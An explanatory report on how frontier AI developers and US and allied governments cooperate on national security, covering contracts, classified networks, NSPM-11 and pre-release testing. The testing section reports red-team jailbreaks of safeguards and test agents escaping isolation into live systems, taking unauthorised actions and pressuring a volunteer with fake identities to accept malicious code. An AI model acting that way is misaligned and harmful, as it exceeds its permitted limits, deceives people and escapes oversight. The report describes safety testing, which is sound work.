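# Government and industry cooperation on national security: how AI developers and their own and allied governments can work together

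## Why governments depend on private AI developers

Governments want the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) for defence, intelligence and cybersecurity, and private companies make it. The most capable AI models at a given time are called frontier models. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their best-known products are large language models, which read and write text and computer code and can work through long tasks with little supervision. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the data centres where the models run. Government agencies buy from both the frontier developers and the cloud companies.

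Unlike many earlier military technologies, recent advances in AI came mostly from outside government. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024), President Biden recalled that US national security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. The advances in AI depend on huge concentrations of specialised computing power and on deep engineering expertise, and the private sector has much of both.

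*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses what dependence on private AI developers means for the US military, the intelligence agencies and other US agencies with a national security role. Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), says that the cloud companies built the computing power and the developers built the models. The United States is a very big buyer, but by Nguyen's account it relies on systems that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

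A government that relies on private AI developers is subject to their commercial decisions. A developer chooses when to release or retire a model, what the model will refuse to do, and which uses the contract forbids, often with a mass market in mind. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, treats commercial incentives as a national security matter because they will influence how reliable AI systems are, how far companies limit misuse, and how the technology spreads abroad.

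Governments depend only partly on private AI developers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows agencies to adapt open-source models, and to customise or develop their own systems where a commercial product would not suit the mission or its security. Developers also need things that only a state has, such as secret weapons data. Without that data, a company cannot fully test whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. In NSM-25, the White House gave the lead in testing AI models for nuclear risks to the Energy Department, which holds such data.

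### Who does what

A single deployment can involve four parties. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, which the current administration calls the Department of War. The announcement also described Anthropic's existing government work, in which Anthropic trained the models, including a Claude Gov version for national security customers, and Amazon Web Services supplied the infrastructure. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to military and intelligence agencies, helped build Claude into the daily work of staff on classified networks. A firm in Palantir's role, called an integrator, connects a model to an agency's own records and tools. An analyst may spend the day in the integrator's software and never deal with the developer.

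One company may fill several of these roles. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. It called all eight frontier AI companies, but their roles differ. OpenAI trains models, as does SpaceX, which now includes xAI (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Google both trains and hosts models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are included chiefly as hosts, Nvidia designs chips, and Reflection is a start-up that develops models. Martin (*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026) attributed Anthropic's absence to a dispute over its limits on military use, during which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have disagreed about that label. In August a judge ruled against the Pentagon (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation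 was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), and in September a federal appeals court ruled in its favour (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The War Department buys and uses AI models. By its count, over 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, in the platform's first five months. This figure doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

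The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's own secret systems, so it deals with AI developers in more than one capacity. In NSM-25, the White House told the NSA's AI Security Center to build classified tests of how far a model, if misused, could speed up cyberattacks. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the centre a part in helping willing companies guard their technology against theft. The NSA also uses AI itself.

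The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models with their developers, who take part voluntarily. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In NSM-25, the White House assigned the institute to examine how a model could harm public safety and national security in the wrong hands, and left each agency to judge whether a model was fit for its own national security work. CAISI also works with companies to develop tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI [sic] partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk that a model poses in chemistry.

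The British government set up its own testing body, the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It has worked alongside its American counterpart since the first testing agreements.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are all American companies, so allied defence ministries and intelligence agencies that want to use these companies' models for secret work depend on a foreign supplier and on the US government. Allies face limits even when they share a Pentagon system. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency, requires the administrators of all but the least sensitive cloud systems to be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons". Foreign users need an official's approval.

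### Networks and authorisation

An unclassified network carries ordinary government business and usually has some connection to the internet. A classified network carries secrets, is separate from the internet, and is open only to people with a security clearance. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) makes finer distinctions for information in the cloud, assigning it to one of four "impact levels", numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6.

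| Impact level | Information | How users and data connect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, with no special controls | Through the cloud company's own internet connection |
| 4 | Unclassified but controlled | Through an access point that the Pentagon monitors |
| 5 | Controlled and in need of extra protection, including unclassified national security systems | As at level 4 |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | Only in clouds for the Pentagon or the federal government that stand alone or join Secret networks |

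Work classified above Secret falls under other rules. The "Impact Level 7" in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement presumably refers to such work, since DISA's guide has no Level 7.

A company that hosts data does not have to be able to read it. At every level, DISA requires that the Pentagon be able to encrypt its stored data and keep sole control of the keys. This makes it harder for a cloud company's staff to look at the data, and it lets the Pentagon destroy data permanently by destroying the key, without the company's help. If an application cannot work that way, an official must accept the risk.

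Accepting risk is also central to a security authorisation, the formal decision that a system is safe enough to run on a government network. *Authorization*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the organisation, individuals and the nation. The decision does not certify that the system is free of flaws.

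Running a system on one of the Pentagon's commercial clouds requires two approvals. First, the cloud service itself needs a provisional authorisation at a given impact level. The programme manager who wants to use the cloud must then obtain an authority to operate for the particular system. Palmer (2025), a vice-president at Google's public-sector business, announced that Google's isolated cloud had won authorisation at impact level 6, but a unit that wanted to build a tool on that cloud still needed an authority to operate for the tool.

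### Weights, safeguards and isolated networks

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model is very expensive, but afterwards a computer needs only the weights and fairly ordinary software to run it, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The White House classed weights among "critical technical artifacts" in NSM-25, meaning information that would make a model's abilities substantially cheaper to recreate or use if someone other than the developer obtained it.

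A developer can keep a model's weights on servers it controls and let customers send in questions, but this does not work for a network with no outside connection. Someone has to install a copy of the weights inside such a network, where the developer may be unable to see how people use the model. The government then shares responsibility for protecting the company's most valuable property.

Safeguards are measures a developer uses to limit what a model will do. Some are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers and can block them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes both kinds. OpenAI promised to supply only models with safety training, to run and update its own classifiers, and to deploy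 only in the cloud, so that it could check for itself whether the Pentagon kept to the agreed limits.

Refusals that make sense for the public can get in the way of government work. A model might reasonably refuse to work with a document marked secret from a member of the public, but intelligence analysts read such documents routinely. Anthropic built its government models partly to address this. According to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic gives no figures for the difference, but says the models went through the same safety testing as its others.

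Developers update their public models by replacing them on their own servers, so a user's next question goes to the new model. Models on isolated networks are not updated this way. An early example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft put on a cloud with no internet connection, for US intelligence agencies handling top-secret material, as Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*. The work took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. The model was static, meaning it could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them. This kept secrets from entering the model and surfacing in later answers, and it also kept the model exactly as it was when installed. About 10,000 people could in theory have used it, but when Microsoft announced the service, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit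 it.

Updating such a system involves physically carrying files to it. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how to install the company's isolated cloud software ("air-gapped" means cut off from outside networks). Staff download the files on a connected machine, copy them to a portable drive, take the drive to the isolated site and upload them there. They then compute a checksum, a short string that changes if any part of a file has changed, and compare it with the published one to check that nothing was damaged or altered on the way. The site also needs enough processors, memory and storage. Because it cannot borrow spare capacity from the public cloud, a larger new model may have to wait for new machines.

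### From Project Maven to NSPM-11

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military work, beginning with the analysis of drone footage. Google was one of its contractors. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned, and that June the company said it would not renew the contract. The episode showed that opposition from a supplier's own staff could end its part in a defence project, but other firms took up the work. According to court filings from June 2026, the US military used a government version of xAI's Grok within the Maven system during its operations against Iran.

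Formal cooperation on testing began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed the agreements announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Two months later President Biden signed NSM-25, which carried out the national security part of an October 2023 executive order on AI. The White House ordered the safety institute to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, and told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to find faster ways of buying AI. The memorandum also required a list of prohibited uses, extra precautions for "high-impact" ones, and a chief AI officer in every agency it covered. President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, complaining of "undue bureaucracy". Nguyen and Horowitz record that Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, nevertheless saw more continuity than change in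 the policy itself. Both presidents assumed that companies would supply the models.

### The jobs that cooperation comprises

A developer and a government first settle what each owes the other, before anyone signs a contract. Testing comes next, ideally before the public can use the model. An agency that wants the model must then buy it, authorise it and install it on the right networks. Because a better model will follow within months, the agency must also learn to replace models without interrupting the people who rely on them. Both sides have to agree on which uses the contract permits and who controls the model once it is in service. Developers need protection from thieves and foreign spies. When a model or its makers find something dangerous, such as a flaw in widely used software, someone has to decide whom to tell and when. Allied governments want access too, on terms they can trust.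 Finally, someone outside the partnership has to be able to check that it works and that the people running it are held accountable.

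## Deciding what each side owes the other

A frontier developer and a government that expect to cooperate closely have an understanding of how they will treat each other, and it outlasts any one contract. In the United States, that understanding is spread across presidential directives, Pentagon contracts and the policies that developers publish about their government work.

### What governments ask of developers

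Governments want to see a model before the public does. President Trump's June 2026 executive order encouraged developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Pentagon had already arranged another kind of advance notice through similar contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, whose agreement dates from July 2025. The four companies promised it access to their best language models and briefings on how the models perform and where the technology is likely to go next. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes these terms, drawing on more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit.

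Agencies also need a reliable supply of AI. In NSPM-11, the White House told them to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", and called for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". The second aim explains the no-disable rule, which requires that no company be able to switch off or materially change a fielded system without government approval.

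Putting AI on classified networks takes people as well as software. The Intercept found that on 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to place its engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. The engineers can work as far forward as the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. Anthropic was already on these networks, and its chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first frontier developer there.

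NSPM-11 places no general duty on developers to protect their model weights. The White House told agencies to write baseline security practices for the national security enterprise, and it offers "willing" companies help in guarding their frontier models.

Finally, governments want warning of dangerous capabilities, which a developer usually learns about first. The July 2025 contracts provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of coming models so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have included little evidence. Khlaaf wants independent assessment instead. These objections are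 a good reason for governments to run their own tests, but they would still need the companies' warnings, because outsiders cannot test a model they don't know about.

### What developers ask in return

Threat intelligence is the easiest request for a government to meet. Under the July 2025 contracts, the Pentagon may give the companies test data, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. In NSPM-11, the White House added a longer list of possible help: joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, security research that companies could not do alone, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to arms manufacturers. On its policy page, Anthropic asks for strict export controls on advanced chips and protection against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers without permission.

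Developers also need staff with security clearances, which only the government can grant. The White House offered to help vet personnel. It also told agencies to coordinate their approaches to companies where practicable, so that developers do not have to deal with each agency separately.

Predictable government buying has the least support in the published texts. The White House ordered agencies to update their procurement processes so they can adopt new models quickly, but it did not promise to buy any particular volume. Neither Anthropic's policy page nor OpenAI's principles for national security work includes a request for such a promise. The companies do care about the money, though. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that they were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. Anthropic's only public request for steady spending is that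 Congress and the agencies fund the government's testing teams well and for the long term.

The companies are much more explicit about limits. OpenAI rules out support for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and for uses that evade the law or oversight. It plans to apply these principles case by case and treat its decisions as precedents, as courts do. It also says that "sustained or systemic misalignment" with a partner may lead it to narrow, suspend or end the partnership. This is hard to reconcile with the government's demand for a supply that nobody can cut off. The two positions are compatible only if the contract specifies how a developer may leave and gives the agency enough notice to move to another model.

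Developers want fair treatment when the government acts against them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but asks for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) looks to legislation for safeguards around the riskiest military uses. Both companies would rather have Congress settle some of these questions than negotiate them with one department.

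### NSPM-11

NSPM-11 comes closest to a full statement of the government's side. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials and no companies, so it affects developers through the rules and contracts those officials write. In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four "pillars" to become contract requirements.

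Under the adoption pillar, agencies are to find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and keep up "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". Under the adaptation pillar, they are to buy from suppliers large and small and, where possible, share the models they customise with one another.

Assurance is the most technical of the four pillars. Agencies must make sure a system is reliable (it performs as required under given conditions), robust (it keeps performing when conditions change), steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what the system does and correct it. The no-disable rule also belongs to this pillar.

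The accountability provisions bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and they make commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the civil liberties language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In the commentary with Nguyen, Horowitz views the memorandum more favorably because experts from both parties have long wanted humans to stay responsible for military AI, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

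Trump repealed NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the new memorandum keeps the earlier language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Nguyen sees more of the testing moving from the civilian institute into the national security agencies, and assurance becoming a term of the contract.

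The repeal took effect immediately, but the replacement rules were not due for three months. Until then, agencies had only the general policy in NSPM-11 and any of their own rules they had kept. The White House set two deadlines for the new work.

| Deadline | Task | Lead officials |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (3 September 2026) | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
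| | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director |
| | Issue a classified annex | Not named |
| | Plan access to computing power, including secure facilities and a test range | President's science adviser; budget director |
| 120 days (3 October 2026) | Update procurement for rapid onboarding from several vendors | Secretary of War; intelligence chiefs |
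| | Develop security partnerships with willing companies | Secretaries of War and Energy; Director of National Intelligence; NSA director |
| | Start joint exchanges of data and models among agencies | The same four officials |
| | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| | Create an AI curriculum for national security staff | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War |
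| | Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War; NSA director |
| | Submit standard testing methods for review | Secretary of War, through the NSA; Director of National Intelligence |

These deadlines are weaker than they look. For some tasks the officials must issue a finished rule, but for the expert reserve they need only "initiate efforts", and the testing methods go to the White House for review before publication, so an agency could meet a deadline without making anything public. All the work depends on available funds, and the last section of NSPM-11 denies outsiders any right to enforce it in court. The yearly reviews may matter more in the long run. Every year, the Pentagon must revisit its autonomous weapons directive and agencies must revisit their own AI guidance.

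NSPM-11 requires agencies, where the law allows, to end contracts with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, even if the company is only a subcontractor. It sets no deadline for doing so. Agencies can end a contract "for default", meaning that the company failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year, for example to keep testing a model or sharing threat intelligence, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. NSPM-11 doesn't define a "pattern of conduct", so a developer that argues hard over usage restrictions in two successive negotiations can't be sure whether it has shown one.

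### Purchase, agreement, contract or compulsion

The quickest way for an agency to get a frontier model is to buy it on the same terms as any business. The developer has spread its costs over a mass market, and the agency can change supplier. But the terms are written for the general public. OpenAI once prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, which ruled out much of what a military does. It later changed those rules of its own accord. A buyer on standard terms also gets no early access to the next model and no warning of what it can do.

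Voluntary agreements let the two sides begin before they know exactly what they want from each other. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations with the two government testing bodies grew into an ongoing partnership, in which the testers had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. A developer in such a partnership has to commit staff time and let outsiders examine an unreleased product. The usual objection to voluntary schemes is that the developer can withdraw.

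Voluntary agreements bind neither the company nor the government. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and others spent weeks trying to break the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before launch. Washington still ordered restrictions on the model soon after it launched. It is also not always clear how voluntary an agreement is when the government asking for it is a large customer and a regulator. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, counts OpenAI's acceptance of a government-supervised rollout of GPT-5.6 among the signs that governments now treat frontier models as strategic assets. Informal arrangements are also hard to scrutinise. In August 2026 Tucker reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

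Under a binding contract, the buyer pays the company, and each side can hold the other to specific promises. The July 2025 agreements committed the companies to provide training sessions, simulated crises and advice on the Pentagon's AI strategy as well as software. The parties kept adding to the list of things to deliver. Such contracts take a long time to negotiate, and each covers only one company and one buyer. They are most likely to break down when the parties want to extend them. Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together under the 2025 contract, then fell out over a follow-up deal for classified networks because Anthropic wanted it to forbid domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own deal in the same weeks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed". Outsiders can't easily judge the result. In the copy that The Intercept obtained, the government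 had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section.

Legal compulsion works quickly, even on companies that refuse everything else. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use national security powers against Anthropic if it did not drop its restrictions by the 27th, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Existing law may be poorly suited to such demands. The main authority for directing industry is the Defense Production Act. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the Act mostly works by making companies fill government orders before those of other customers.

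On 12 June 2026, the government took a different legal route and sent Anthropic an export control directive, an order under the rules that keep sensitive technology from foreigners. By Anthropic's account, the order barred all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company cut off every customer that day. The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

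That account comes from the company that received the order, and the officials may have known more than they told it. Even so, the order was poorly suited to its purpose, because it was aimed at foreigners but stopped service to Americans too. It also affects other developers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

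### Investing on an expectation

Whichever form they choose, both sides have to spend money and time well before they see the benefit. Getting staff security clearances and fitting out secure rooms takes a long time, and Microsoft needed 18 months to put one version of GPT-4 on an isolated cloud. Much of this investment is useless outside the relationship, which creates a risk economists call "hold-up". Once a company has built a secure data centre for one customer, that customer can demand better terms, and a company that foresees this may never build it. An agency runs the same risk when it trains its analysts on one developer's model and arranges its work around it.

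Contracts give limited protection, because they are short and the government can end them for convenience. Presidential memoranda can be short-lived too, and NSM-25 lasted less than two years. The investment is reasonable because of how each side expects the other to behave next time, even if those expectations are unwritten. If an agency has warned its suppliers before changing the rules and has kept buying through several generations of models, a developer can hire engineers and put them forward for clearance before the next contract exists. An agency can likewise prepare machines for new models if its developers have always delivered them promptly.

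A shared expectation also reduces the competitive disadvantage of strict security. The strictest security slows research and makes hiring harder, so a company that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals. Belfield therefore thinks companies are unlikely to adopt it unless the government requires all of them to and helps them do so.

The dispute of early 2026 damaged each side's expectations of the other. Anthropic had invested early in classified work, but the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Officials saw a supplier refuse terms they considered essential. Eight other companies still signed up for classified networks in May, so the dispute did not scare suppliers away from the market. It may have made them less willing to invest beyond what a contract pays for, though nobody has measured that. Nguyen proposes that Congress put the main parts of NSPM-11 into law, which would turn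 the administration's position into "a clear, credible commitment". A statute would be harder to reverse than a memorandum, but it would also depend on officials who respect it, so Horowitz's worry would remain.

### A joint enterprise with allies

In the most ambitious form of cooperation, governments and companies would build frontier models together. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" whose members would be the United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. His paper was posted in July 2025 but is dated September 2024, before most of the events described here.

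Belfield considers the F-35 fighter programme a closer model for such a project than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Lockheed Martin leads the F-35 work, allies share the cost, and those that pay more get earlier access and more of the technology. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. People often call these projects a "CERN for AI", which Belfield finds misleading because CERN's research has little military use and rival states can safely take part in it.

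The partnership would grow in five phases. The members would first agree on a pilot and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips. They would then build a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it, with thorough testing before, during and after training. If that went well, they would repeat this with a larger cluster every year or two. In the fourth phase, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, but governments would not ban the other projects. In the last phase, the partnership would offer rival states, above all China, a way to verify what it was doing without letting them join. Members could use a model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country could hold a copy of the weights.

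Belfield's main argument is about cost. A training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Belfield says the case becomes much weaker if progress stops depending so heavily on computing power. It is also weaker while private investors are willing to pay. Anthropic, for example, says it is investing $50 billion in American computing infrastructure.

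Belfield also ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and several rest on the idea that having many members would make it harder for a project to act recklessly or in secret.

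The clusters would stand in the United States, where American security agencies would guard the buildings and networks and vet the staff. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which only the top two levels protect against determined states. No company had reached the third level when Belfield wrote. Moving up would require intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices at work, which Belfield expects would hurt recruitment and slow research. More members would also mean more potential spies, as when Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

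Belfield's main concern is that the US government "may simply not want to share any access" to advanced AI, or any of its benefits, with other states or companies. After the Second World War, the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb they had helped to develop. Even in the version Belfield thinks most likely, Washington would make the decisions, and allies would have only the right to be consulted and to leave. Allies have some leverage, because Dutch and Taiwanese firms are essential to the chip supply and other countries have talent and cheap energy. They could threaten to build their own project, but Belfield calls that very much a second-best option, not least because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

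Events since then have mostly confirmed these doubts. In NSPM-11, the White House told the Secretary of State to share findings about foreign AI threats with allies "as appropriate", but did not mention building models with them. A week later the directive to Anthropic cut off allied citizens along with everyone else. The companies also have their own reasons to keep the work in America. OpenAI's security policy for work with other countries lists keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure there as one of three guiding principles. Allies have made more progress by dealing with developers directly. By July 2026 OpenAI had agreed to give Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands special access to its models for cyber defence, though the arrangement gives them no part in building the technology.

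## Testing models before release

Once a developer and a government know what to expect of each other, their first practical job is to test new models before release. Officials want to know whether a model would help someone break into computers or build a weapon, and the developer wants to learn of weak safeguards in time to fix them. In the United States, CAISI does this testing under agreements with individual companies. Since June 2026, the NSA has also had a leading role under a presidential order on models with advanced hacking abilities. The government has published very little about how it applies that order.

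### From agreement to repairs

The developer and the testing body first sign an agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to their major new models before and after release. The two companies later renegotiated the terms to fit CAISI's directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

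The two sides then agree on the form of access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) lists three possibilities for the NSA: using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or getting access to test the security of classified networks. A company-run service keeps the weights in one place, but the company's staff may be able to see what the testers ask. A government copy hides the questions from the company but gives spies a second place to steal the weights from.

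An agency's access has depended on the arrangements it made. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at hacking. The NSA and CAISI could use it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, could not, as Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

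Testers also ask for versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and anyone who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights can use that ability. CAISI said in May 2026 that it would examine versions with safeguards removed for hacking and misuse risks, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*. Anthropic's 2025 account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI describes a range of versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. Comparing these versions lets testers separate what a model can do from how well the company restrains it.

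These tests carry their own risks. In July 2026 OpenAI loosened a model's safeguards to test how well it could exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the agent broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. UK AISI disclosed in August that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. A government that asks for a model with looser safeguards therefore needs to run it in a properly isolated environment and have people monitor it throughout.

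Some testing has to happen in classified settings, because a realistic question about a nuclear weapon or a military network may itself be secret. Testers can't type such a question into a company's ordinary service, so they need a secure system that holds the model. Company staff need clearances before they can see the results. Secrecy also makes the last step, reporting back, harder. A description of how a safeguard failed is much more useful to a developer than a pass-or-fail result, but it may contain classified information.

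Most published examples of government testers reporting back to developers come from unclassified work. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI found several ways around Anthropic's classifiers, including a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different forbidden requests. Anthropic says it responded by redesigning part of its safeguards to close off the whole class of attack. OpenAI gave a similar account in September 2025. CAISI had studied ChatGPT Agent before launch and then attacked the released version of the product, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

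Both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to pick examples that ended in a repair. The ChatGPT Agent case is still useful because early access helped only after the launch, once the testers knew the system well enough to attack it properly. The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests that tests before release also miss problems.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is enough to call the testing routine, but the number doesn't show how often developers changed anything as a result, and outsiders may now find that harder to learn. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration about these reports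 (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks, including a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring a model's hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

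A model becomes a covered frontier model when its hacking abilities pass a threshold that these officials set. The NSA's director decides whether a model has passed it after consulting the National Cyber Director, who runs cyber policy at the White House, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the War Department. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a say in designing the process, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it about a particular model. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

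The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. CAISI's agreements would be a better way to test such a model, since CAISI has also worked on tests for chemistry.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". That access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, insider risk and how officials may use the model. Developers and officials work together to choose the trusted partners, who are meant to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

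The order's 30-day window comes before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it less precisely as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have the model before the public does, so under the order a model could spend 30 days with the government and then several months with selected customers.

The 30-day window was a compromise. A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Frontier developers now release new models every few months, so a month is a significant delay. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider building the 30 days into their release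 plans.

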